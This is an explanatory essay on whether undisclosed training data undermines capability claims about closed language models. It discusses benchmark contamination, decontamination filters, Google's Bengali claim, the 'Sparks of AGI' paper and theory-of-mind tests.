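# Unknown training data as an objection to capability claims about closed AI models

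## How closed models are trained and tested

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The companies behind the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announce each new one with a list of test scores and often claim that it can do things its predecessors could not. They rarely publish the text they trained it on, so critics object that nobody outside the company can rule out that the training data contained the test questions, or something close to them.

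### From raw text to a finished model

Training a model to predict the next word requires only text, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence that breaks off just before the year. From the words so far, the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The training program then calculates the loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave "1776" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers, to lower the loss, then repeats the process on more text.

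This procedure does not distinguish learning a rule from memorizing a passage, because both lower the loss. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, whose lowest possible value is 1. Serrano and colleagues note that a powerful enough model might score close to 1 on text from its own training data.

Developers call this long first phase pretraining. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that European law requires, reports more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, source code, partners' archives and synthetic text that earlier OpenAI models generated. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists much the same sources and adds printed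 texts that the company acquired. Both forms cover all stages of training together and don't give the share of any source, but most of this material is used in pretraining.

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further in a second phase called post-training. They can train it on instructions paired with good responses. They can also have people compare answers, then train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI used the latter method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, on GPT-4.

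Reinforcement learning on graded tasks works differently. The model attempts a problem, often many times. A grader scores each attempt, for instance by checking the final number or by running the finished code, and training then raises the probability of the steps that led to high scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its reasoning models learn in this way to write out a long chain of thought before answering, to try different strategies and to recognize their mistakes. (A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities and risks.)

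The data added at this stage is mostly tasks and rules for grading them. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real office work, and Anthropic lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning among its training text. Neither company publishes the tasks in these summaries. This omission matters more than it once did. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after post-training, so the pretraining text was the obvious place to look for leaked answers. A large set of graded mathematics problems, however, may resemble a mathematics test far more closely than an ordinary web page does.

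### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known older benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. Many newer benchmarks use tasks instead of questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on tests of software engineering, computer use and professional work, where the score usually depends on whether the model completed the task.

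Readers use a model's test score to infer how it would do on other questions of the same kind. That inference fails if the model had the test questions beforehand. Serrano and colleagues compare this with a student who gets the final exam a few weeks early. Whatever the student's intentions, the instructor cannot take a high mark as proof of learning. Machine learning researchers therefore separate training data from test data, and treat it as a cardinal rule that test data must not be used for anything before the final test. This was easy to enforce in older work, because the same researcher owned one dataset and split it in two. When a model is trained on a large part of the public web, the person who writes the test does not control the training data and often cannot see it.

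Scores also depend on what the tester puts in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, defined the usual conditions. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question, such as "translate English to French" and an English word. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The model's parameters don't change during these tests, so it retains nothing from the examples after the prompt ends. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Because changing the prompt raised the same model's score on the same benchmark by about seven points, comparisons between models mean little unless the conditions match.

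"Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no examples of the task; the training data may have contained thousands. Brown and colleagues state explicitly that their terms leave open whether a model learns a new task when prompted or recognizes a pattern from training.

### Three degrees of openness

The terms "open" and "closed" cover at least two distinctions between models, though people often use them as if there were only one. A developer can release the finished model without releasing what went into it.

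Outsiders use GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, by sending text to OpenAI's service and getting text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a service may combine the language model with hidden instructions, web search and filters, so an outsider's test measures the whole system. The provider can also change or withdraw the system, and then nobody can repeat the test.

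DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not have those difficulties. Anyone with enough computing power can download its weights (the trained parameters), keep a fixed copy and examine the probabilities it computes. But DeepSeek has not published the training data, and nobody can recover a list of the training documents from the weights. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the weights and the training text of its model Olmo 3, so researchers can search the text for a test question.

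The objection about hidden exposure depends on whether a model's training data is public. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4 are both closed-data models, and Olmo 3 is an open-data model. Michaelov and colleagues recommend downloadable models for most research, but warn that an unknown overlap between training and test data can still confound results obtained with them. Developers that release weights are not generally more open about other matters either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of downloadable models, averaged 30, below the overall average of about 40.

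### How disclosure shrank

AI developers have not always kept their training data secret. In their 2020 paper on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues included a section on the training dataset, an appendix on how they filtered Common Crawl, and another on overlap with test sets. Google's researchers described the data mixture used to train PaLM, a larger model, in their 2022 paper.

OpenAI broke with earlier practice in March 2023, when it released its report on GPT-4. It disclosed that the training data included public internet text and licensed material, but declined to give further details of how it had built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did publish the results of its own checks for test questions in the training data, exam by exam, but readers had no means of repeating those checks.

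Wan and colleagues found that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque topics. The fall may be partly due to the revised set of questions used in 2025. One new question, directly relevant to the objection, is whether developers measure and disclose the overlap between their training data and the tests they report, and no company did so adequately.

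There have been some moves toward greater disclosure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came with an assurance that it contained more essential information than earlier cards. Lawmakers have since forced some disclosure, but it has stayed general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings, among the first under California's training-data law, as broad and well short of naming specific datasets.

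The leading developers describe their training data even more briefly in their system cards. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI states in a single sentence that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic describes the data behind Claude Fable 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets and synthetic data, and mentions removing duplicates.

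The European summaries are fuller, but they are meant to provide transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and data protection. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires them for these reasons, so the form asks for size ranges and kinds of source. OpenAI's answers show that the crawler visited academic repositories and patent sites, but the form can't show whether a given physics problem was on one of the pages.

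The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F. The grades assess the paperwork and say nothing direct about test questions, though the order is what one would expect:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (open-data, Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | C | D+ |
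| DeepSeek-V4 (downloadable, data unpublished) | D+ | D+ |

The training cutoff is one disclosure that does help testers. It is the date after which no material is meant to have entered a model's training data, so a question written later cannot have leaked into that data. But the published date can be imprecise. OpenAI reports that its crawling for GPT-6 Astra ended around May 2026, while some of the other data dates from as late as 6 August, four weeks before release. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the "knowledge cutoff" of Claude Fable 5.1, which indicates how recent the model's information is and need not be the date of the last training example. Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 in the model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. A careful tester uses the latest date given, or the release date.

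### Words for exposure, and for what lies beyond it

One invented test question can illustrate most of the terms used in this debate: "A train leaves at 3:40 and arrives at 5:15. How many minutes does the journey take?" The answer is 95.

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers, or close equivalents, are in the training data. A web page that reprints the train question word for word is an exact duplicate, even if the formatting differs. A page that asks how long a film runs if it starts at 3:40 and ends at 5:15 is a semantic duplicate, because the wording is different but anyone who can solve one question can solve the other. Decontamination is the attempt to filter out such pages before training, for example by deleting every page that shares a long run of words with the question. That filter would remove the reprint but leave the film question in the training data. Contamination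 can happen by accident. While checking GPT-4, OpenAI found that parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench had been mixed into the training set, and dropped the benchmark from its results.

Training on the test task means giving the model practice on the same kind of problem, such as thousands of timetable sums, but none of the benchmark's test questions. OpenAI did this openly with GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems with separate practice and test questions. It included part of the practice set in GPT-4's pretraining data and marked the resulting score of 92.0% with an asterisk. Many people would call that legitimate study, but it changes what the score can be compared with.

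Testers can work around the possibility that a model saw the test questions in training. A fresh test uses questions written or released after the training cutoff, such as sums based on next year's timetable. An altered test keeps a familiar task but changes a detail so that a remembered answer is wrong. If an hour had only 50 minutes, for example, the train journey would take 75 minutes, and an answer of 95 would be a sign that the model was relying on memory.

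The remaining terms describe what developers and researchers claim to have found. Out-of-distribution generalization is success on inputs that differ in kind from the training data, as when a model trained only on journeys within one time zone also handles journeys across several. "Emergent ability" has two common meanings. Some people use it for an ability the model was never trained for, such as doing timetable sums when it was trained only to translate. Others use it for an ability that large models have and small ones lack, as when a small model fails the train question and a larger one of the same design answers it correctly. An ability can be emergent in the second sense but not the first if the large model was trained on that task.

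An existence proof supports a more modest claim. If a model once plans a valid route through forty connecting trains, then a system of that kind can do so, and anyone with the timetable can confirm it. The result doesn't show how often the model would succeed again or how it succeeded. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models as evidence for such modest claims. Most announcements make the larger claim that a score reflects a general ability, which will carry over to problems new to the model. The objection concerns what can be concluded from such a score when the training data is unknown.

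## Why hidden training data weakens a claim of new ability

Suppose a developer announces that its closed-data model can reason about legal disputes, and points to a set of disputes that the model resolved correctly. The objection to this claim can be written as an argument in five steps:

1. The evidence that the model has the ability is its success on certain test tasks.
2. A model without the ability can succeed on those tasks if its training data contained them, or contained material close enough to supply the answers.
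3. Success is therefore good evidence of the ability only for someone who has reason to think that the training data contained no such material.
4. The developer has not published the training data, and outsiders have no other reason of that kind.
5. The success therefore does not give outsiders good evidence that the model has the ability.

Critics sometimes overstate this conclusion. It leaves open whether the model has the ability and whether its training data included the test tasks. Philosophers call such an objection undercutting. For example, someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall loses their reason for thinking the wall is red, but the wall may still be red. The conclusion also applies only to outsiders, since the developer's staff can search the data.

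Developers and testers can address the fourth premise. It is false for a model with open training data, such as Olmo 3, and a good fresh test can give outsiders a reason to accept a claim of new ability without seeing the data.

### Six meanings of "emergent"

How much the objection matters depends on what the developer is claiming, and "emergent" has more than the two common meanings. In *Position*, a critical review of common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) found at least four uses of "emergent property" and split one ambiguous use into two readings.

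| A property is emergent if... | Does showing it require the training data? |
|---|---|
| the model has it without explicit training for it | It depends on which of the last two rows the speaker means |
| the model learned it from its pretraining data | Yes, to trace it to that data |
| small models lack it and large ones have it | No, but explaining it does |
| it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow | No, but explaining it does |
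| the model had no training data for it | Yes |
| the developers did not know they had trained the model for it | No, it depends on what the developers knew |

A researcher can show that large models have an ability that small ones lack just by testing models of several sizes. But Rogers and Luccioni point out that if the training data resembled the test, the larger model would do better anyway, because it has more capacity to learn from that data.

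The definition in the last row is uninteresting because it is so easy to satisfy. ChatGPT could produce plausible chess moves, though many were illegal, and the web is full of chess transcripts. Rogers and Luccioni remark that if this counts as emergence, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web.

The objection is strongest against the claim that a model had no training data for an ability. Rogers and Luccioni consider this claim impossible to prove for commercial models with undisclosed data. They say nobody has proved it for open-data models either, because researchers have no method for relating the amount and kind of evidence in the training text to a particular output. They also think that writing new test questions does not solve the problem, because methods for comparing test and training data catch little beyond exact matches, and a "new" question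 may closely resemble something in the training data. They cite an earlier finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering datasets had near-duplicates in the training portion, and those datasets were tiny compared with a language model's training data.

All this shows that the evidence was missing in 2024, but not that no such ability exists. Rogers and Luccioni lean towards the view that it doesn't exist, and suggest that belief in it may be wishful thinking. In a survey reported by Rogers (2025), most of the 220 researchers and doctoral students in language processing also did not believe that language models have emergent properties.

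### Google's Bengali claim

In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to BuzzFeed News, the correspondent Scott Pelley told viewers that a Google program had "adapted on its own" to questions in Bengali, a language he said it was not trained to know. The program was PaLM. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that it could "translate all of Bengali" after very little prompting.

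Google's own paper on PaLM contradicted Pelley. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that the paper listed Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News gives Bengali's share as 0.026%, while Fox News, reporting on the same thread of posts, gives 0.006%. Because the training data totaled 780 billion tokens, even these small shares correspond to roughly 200 million and 47 million tokens of Bengali.

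A Google spokesperson, Jason Post, replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Post said Google had trained the model on basic sentence completion in many languages, and the model had learned by itself to translate and answer questions. On stage in 2022, Pichai had said more specifically that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Parallel text is the same passage in two languages. Serrano and colleagues give the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, published in English and French, as a classic example.

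Outsiders could not check Pichai's claim, because Google had published each language's share of the training data but not the text. A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), a team that included two Google researchers, checked it in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They used software to find passages in PaLM's training data that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, then searched those passages for pairs of sentences with closely matching meanings. They found more than 30 million pairs. In the Bengali data, 64,012 passages mixed Bengali with English, and 16,138 of these contained at least one translated sentence, for a total of 43,046 pairs.

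The software makes mistakes, so some of these pairs must be spurious. But a separate translation program that Briakou and colleagues trained on the French pairs did almost as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. Pichai's statement was almost certainly false.

The translations also affected what models learned. Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up 0.5% of the training examples. They scored the models' translations using BLEU, a 100-point scale of agreement with human translations. Removing those passages lowered a one-billion-parameter model's score from 12.5 to 5.1 when it translated into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian. An eight-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2, so the larger model depended less on ready-made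 translations. The full PaLM had 540 billion parameters, and we can't tell from these experiments how much the 43,046 Bengali pairs helped it.

Post's defence is still partly right. PaLM learned to translate Bengali although nobody at Google set out to teach it, which counts as emergence under one of Rogers and Luccioni's definitions. But PaLM had relevant training data, and viewers of *60 Minutes* would have understood that it had none. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, separately asked what Manyika meant by "all of Bengali" and how Google had tested it.

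### How much a success is worth

Google's researchers could settle the Bengali question by looking. Outsiders usually have to decide, without looking, how far a success should change their minds. A success supports the hypothesis that a model has an ability only to the extent that success is more probable with the ability than without it. As a formula:

odds of ability after a success = odds before × P(success | ability) ÷ P(success | no ability)

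Here P(success | ability) means the probability of a success if the model has the ability. Hidden training data matters because it affects the other probability. Let *e* be the chance that the training data contained the question or a close equivalent, *r* the chance that a model without the ability would then answer correctly from what it had seen, and *g* its chance of guessing correctly otherwise. Then:

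P(success | no ability) = *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *g*

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model with the ability answers 90% of such questions correctly, whether or not it has seen them. A model without the ability answers 85% correctly if it has seen them and 5% if it hasn't. An observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular model has the ability, and then the model answers one question correctly.

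| Question | Chance of exposure | P(success \| no ability) | Ratio | Observer's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a public website | 80% | 69% | 1.3 | 25% |
| Newly written, but perhaps like an old one | 30% | 29% | 3.1 | 44% |
| Cannot have been seen in any form | 0% | 5% | 18 | 82% |

The same correct answer raises the observer's belief by 5 percentage points in the first case and by 62 in the last. The middle row corresponds to Rogers and Luccioni's doubt about new questions. A 30% chance of a close equivalent removes most, but not all, of the force of the evidence.

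More questions from the same source help less than one might expect. If the model answers five unseen questions correctly, and each success is independent of the others, the ratio is 18 to the fifth power, or almost 1.9 million. But if the five questions come from one public web page, the training data probably contained either all of them or none, and with the same numbers the ratio is only 1.7. A high score on a large public benchmark can therefore be much weaker evidence than one would think from the number of questions.

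A model can also have both the ability and prior exposure to the question, just as a student who saw the exam early may still know the subject well. In the example, even proof that the question was in the training data would leave the observer's estimate at about 21%, close to where it started. That proof would cancel the evidence from the success but give no real reason to think that the model lacks the ability. Exposure may even have produced the ability, if many examples taught the model a general rule.

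It can be hard to tell whether a higher score comes from leaked test data or from a better model. Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, retested ChatGPT on judging whether a tweet supports or opposes a person or cause. Other researchers had recently run the same two public datasets through the service, and OpenAI was using some users' prompts to train new versions. By mid-February 2023 ChatGPT's score had risen by an average of 6.1 points on one dataset and by 0.7 on the other. Either leakage from the earlier study or ordinary improvement could explain a rise, but neither explains why the two datasets differed so much. The researchers concluded that they could neither prove leakage nor rule it out.

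### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that an early version of GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence, although they did not know exactly what OpenAI had trained it on. That month, on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said that standard benchmarks were no longer meaningful because GPT-4 might have seen all of them. He had direct evidence that it had seen BIG-bench, which OpenAI had dropped from its own results because of contamination. GPT-4 could reproduce a secret code that the benchmark's makers had put in its files to detect exposure.

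To get around this, the team invented tasks, checked the public web for anything like them, and tried variations. Bubeck's favourite was asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in mathematical documents. Its code produced an imperfect, rather abstract unicorn with a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck reasoned that nobody would draw a unicorn in a mathematical language, so there was none online to copy, and he said that further experiments had confirmed this.

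GPT-4's TikZ drawing of a unicorn is better evidence of new ability than a benchmark score. Its training data very probably included TikZ code and descriptions of unicorns, but a model trained on these only separately would be much less likely to succeed than one trained on a finished drawing it could copy. The weak point is the assumption that the training data contained no such drawing. A web search can't establish that because, as Rogers and Luccioni note, developers may train on text that is not public. They mention the trickiest test cases that thousands of researchers had typed into GPT-3 when OpenAI's default policy allowed it to train on them. Bubeck himself said that proving a theorem humans did not know how to prove would leave no ambiguity, but GPT-4 could not do this.

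The day after Microsoft publicized the paper, the scientist and author Gary Marcus replied with an essay, "The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?" He wrote that the paper's core claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny", because scientists had no access to the training data. He also relayed a warning from his co-author Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. If so, a new test question might enter the training data soon after somebody tried it. Marcus did not expect Coca-Cola to reveal its formula, but he would not give a company scientific credit for advances that it kept secret. In an earlier post about GPT-4, he had complained that without knowing the training set, nobody could anticipate which problems the model would solve.

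Marcus had good reason to withhold credit, but "cannot be tested" is too strong, because other researchers soon tested one of the paper's claims without seeing any training data.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had "a very advanced level of theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Bubeck said on the podcast that he could not really distinguish it from an adult in this respect. Psychologists often test theory of mind with the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to her own box. Someone who understands Sally's point of view will predict that she will look in the basket when she returns. The story dates from 1985, so it could appear many times in the web text used to train a model.

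In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) objected that the conclusion in "Sparks" rested on only ten examples. They gave GPT-4 a set of stories like Sally and Anne's, then versions with small changes of a kind that Tomer Ullman had devised. GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5% of the questions about characters' beliefs on the ordinary stories. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, so that the character could see where the object was, and 0% when someone put the object *on* the second container instead of *in* it. An older OpenAI model scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two changes.

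These results are strong evidence against a robust ability, since anyone who understood the ordinary stories should find the changed ones easy. They are much weaker evidence that GPT-4 had memorized the originals, and Shapira and colleagues suggest other causes. People rarely write down what is obvious, so surprising endings may be overrepresented in training text, and a model trained to be helpful may treat every detail as important. Rogers and Luccioni cite this study as reaching the opposite conclusion to "Sparks", but the study's actual conclusion is milder, that the models have some theory of mind, though not a robust one.

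Later tests found similar unevenness. *ToMChallenges* (2023) used 30 variations of each of two classic stories, and GPT-4 was near-perfect on some types of question but unreliable overall. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 scored perfectly on a story with exactly the same sequence of events as Sally and Anne's, but did far worse on randomly generated stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same generator.

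In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5, that were trained to reason before they answer. Ullman's altered stories were public by then and might have been in the training data, so the team wrote a new task based on each of his principles. Changes to the tasks disrupted the reasoning models less than earlier models. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to greater reliability in finding the right answer, and doubt that the models reason about minds in a fundamentally new way. A critic could still object that a new story built on a published principle may resemble stories in the training data.

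### Problems with the objection

A critic can always reply that the model may have been trained on something similar, but no outsider can prove that it wasn't. Shapira and colleagues call claims of emergence "unfalsifiable without access to the LLMs' training data", and a developer could say the same of the critic's objection. Insofar as secrecy is the cause, the developer can fix this by allowing a search of the data. But a search would settle nothing if the critic puts no limit on what counts as similar, because training data drawn from much of the web contains something related to almost any question.

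The second premise limits the objection, because exposure matters only if it would let a model succeed without the ability. As the critic counts looser resemblances as exposure, exposure becomes more likely but explains less, because the model has to do more to get from the training text to the answer. That extra work may be exactly what the developer claims the model can do. In the formula, *e* rises towards 1 while *r* falls towards *g*.

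No measure of wording can fix the limit, though, because whether two questions are semantic duplicates depends partly on the learner. For a model that has worked out how to add from a thousand sums, every other sum might count as a duplicate. It is fairest for critics to name in advance the material they think would explain a success. Rogers does something like this in her 2025 slides when she asks whether the ability to translate French would be emergent if the training data contained no parallel texts, no word lists, or no French at all. Each version is a different claim that someone with access to the data could check.

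It is reasonable to ask the developer for evidence first, because the developer makes the claim and only the developer can search the data. Mitchell accused Google of choosing to remain ignorant of the full scope of PaLM's training data (AIwire, 2023), and the search by Briakou and colleagues showed that finding out was feasible. Rogers and Luccioni argue, plausibly, that learning from the data should be the default explanation for high performance until somebody has evidence for another. They also advise researchers not to use closed models as baselines, though they accept that some studies of them, such as audits, are useful.

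Critics who assert that a model merely memorized its answers also need evidence, and secrecy alone is not enough. Shapira and colleagues supported their specific claim, that GPT-4's theory of mind was not robust, with failures that anyone could inspect. Critics ask too much if they demand proof that not one passage among trillions of tokens contributed to an answer, because nobody could provide it. A more reasonable request is to retrain a model without the suspect material and compare the results, as Briakou and colleagues did, although the cost limited them to small models. Retraining also measures the material's average effect, so it can't trace a particular output, as Rogers and Luccioni want a method to do.

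Defenders of the models also point out that people learn from examples. Nobody says a child cannot do long division just because a teacher showed her how. This is a good answer to anyone who treats training on examples as proof that a model lacks an ability. But it does not support the claim that a model acquired an ability without training, and it does not make a test informative if the model has already seen the answers.

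The comparison with people also has limits. Bubeck says that developers are not trying to mimic human learning, and compares training to evolution instead. Among people, success on one theory-of-mind task is some evidence of broader ability. Shapira and colleagues warn that this may not be true of models, and GPT-4's scores of 97.5% and 0% on nearly identical stories support their warning. Testers therefore have to measure how far a model can go beyond its training examples. Bubeck described a comparison between two networks that learned to solve systems of equations with three variables. The network trained only on equations failed on systems with four variables, while the one also trained on Wikipedia could solve systems with four and five.

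## How test questions and near copies enter training data

The value of a correct answer as evidence depends partly on *e*, the chance that the training data contained the question or a close equivalent. Outsiders can't measure *e* for a closed-data model, but they can look at how test questions have reached training data in known cases and how many of these questions developers' filters catch.

### Routes into the data

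The open web is the oldest route. Researchers publish benchmarks, people copy the questions into code repositories and tutorials, and crawlers collect the copies. Brown and colleagues found 132 Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, in GPT-3's training data. LMSYS (2023), a research organization, found significant overlap with popular benchmarks in training datasets including the Stack and RedPajama. A test's source material can also enter training data. PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about the physical world, draws on web pages, and some of those pages were in GPT-3's training data even though OpenAI assembled the data before the test came out.

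The code that GPT-4 could recite from BIG-bench was meant to keep test questions out of training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that developers were supposed to filter out any text containing such a code, known as a canary string. This works only if the developer runs the filter and everyone who copies a question also copies the code.

Researchers have also given test questions to developers directly. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first year of ChatGPT. Of the 255 papers they identified, 212 were relevant, and in 90 of those the researchers had used ChatGPT's website. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed there, but not on what they sent through the programming interface. These researchers exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI.

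That figure estimates what OpenAI could have used, and the review contains no evidence of what the company did use. The estimate also depends on assuming that researchers who mentioned no sampling had entered a whole dataset. But test questions are unusually hard to filter out of text from users. Balloccu and colleagues point out that researchers surround a test question with instructions, cut it short, or alter it to see whether the model still answers correctly. Some also typed in the correct answers.

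More recently, near copies have also entered training data through synthetic text. Developers use one model to rephrase web pages or write exercises for training another. If the source text includes a test question, the output can be a near copy that shares few words with the original. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) note that such pipelines now often produce near copies deliberately and in bulk. They therefore expect closed training data to contain more near copies than the open data they studied.

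Test questions can also end up in post-training data. In the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the Olmo team was using as a benchmark. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, probably because it was trained on test questions. Outsiders could discover the error only because the data was public, and the Olmo team has since fixed it.

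### How a filter matches strings

Developers mostly look for leaked questions by searching for identical strings of words or characters. The procedure that Brown and colleagues designed for GPT-3 had five steps:

1. Convert the test questions and training documents to lower case, remove the punctuation and split the text into words.
2. Search the training documents for every run of 13 consecutive words in a test question.
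3. Ignore any run that matches more than 10 documents, because it is usually a common phrase or legal boilerplate.
4. Delete each remaining match, along with a 200-character window around it. This cuts the document into pieces.
5. Discard pieces shorter than 200 characters, and discard the whole document if it is in more than 10 pieces.

An earlier version of the filter deleted a whole document after one match. It could delete an entire book because a test based on Wikipedia contained one line that the Wikipedia article had quoted from that book.

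OpenAI used a different method to check GPT-4's scores. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a critical essay, quotes the procedure. OpenAI removed everything except letters and digits, then picked three random 50-character strings from each test question, or took the whole question if it was shorter. If any of this text appeared in a training document, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated, dropped it and recalculated the score. OpenAI did not explicitly check the human-feedback data, reasoning that it was far smaller than the pretraining data and unlikely to contain any particular question.

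*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a more gradual measure. Its software takes a 50-character string starting at each word of a test question and calculates the share of these strings that appear in the training text. A question is "clean" below 20%, "dirty" at 80% or above, and "suspicious" in between.

The train question from earlier and its film version show why these methods miss paraphrases:

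- Test question: "A train leaves at 3:40 and arrives at 5:15. How many minutes does the journey take?"
- Near copy: "A film starts at 3:40 and ends at 5:15. How many minutes does it run?"

The test question has 16 words, so it contains four 13-word runs. A page that reprints it matches all four. The longest run the test question shares with the film question is six words, "at 5:15 how many minutes does", or 24 characters without spaces and punctuation, so both filters let the film question through.

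Even a much simpler change can hide a copy from these filters. Suppose a web page keeps the train question but moves both times an hour later, to 4:40 and 6:15. The answer is still 95 minutes, but every run of 13 words and every string of 50 characters in the original includes both times, so neither filter finds a match. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* makes the same criticism about changed names and numbers, and suggests comparing meanings instead.

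### What OpenAI learned from a faulty filter

The filter meant to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data had a bug that made it fail on long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead tried to measure the effect on GPT-3's scores. They marked a test question as dirty if it shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 depending on the benchmark, with any training document. They then compared GPT-3's score on the clean questions with its score on all of them.

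A quarter of the benchmarks had potential contamination in more than half their questions, but scores on the clean questions were mostly about the same as the overall scores. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4.

Such results are difficult to interpret. On DROP, a reading test, the filter flagged over 90% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored 36.5 overall but 29.5 on the clean remainder. The matching documents contained only the passages, which the test supplies anyway, and none of the questions or answers. The lower score therefore probably came from differences between the few clean questions and the rest, not from memorized answers. On PIQA, the score was three points lower on clean questions. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, although it had much less capacity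 to memorize, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They could not prove it and marked the result with an asterisk.

The comparison can also understate the effect of contamination, because it assumes that the clean questions are clean. If the training data contained paraphrases of both the clean and the dirty questions, both scores would be too high and the difference between them could still be zero.

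### Near copies in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for paraphrases of benchmark questions, which string matching misses. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the post-training data of one version of the model, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used an embedding model to convert each piece of text, and each question in four benchmarks, into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then looked for the training texts that most closely matched the questions.

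A close match may only share a topic, so a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, judged up to 100 candidates per question from each training dataset. It counted a pair as duplicates if the training example set the same task as the test question, set a harder task that included it, or supplied the key insight. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the accepted pairs. Checked against 190 hand-labelled pairs, Gemini 3 Flash appeared to accept few false duplicates but miss some real ones, including 30% of the CodeForces cases in which the training task was broader than the test question.

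The search found semantic duplicates for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. It found none for the murder mysteries in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, so finding the rest required checking lower-ranked matches.

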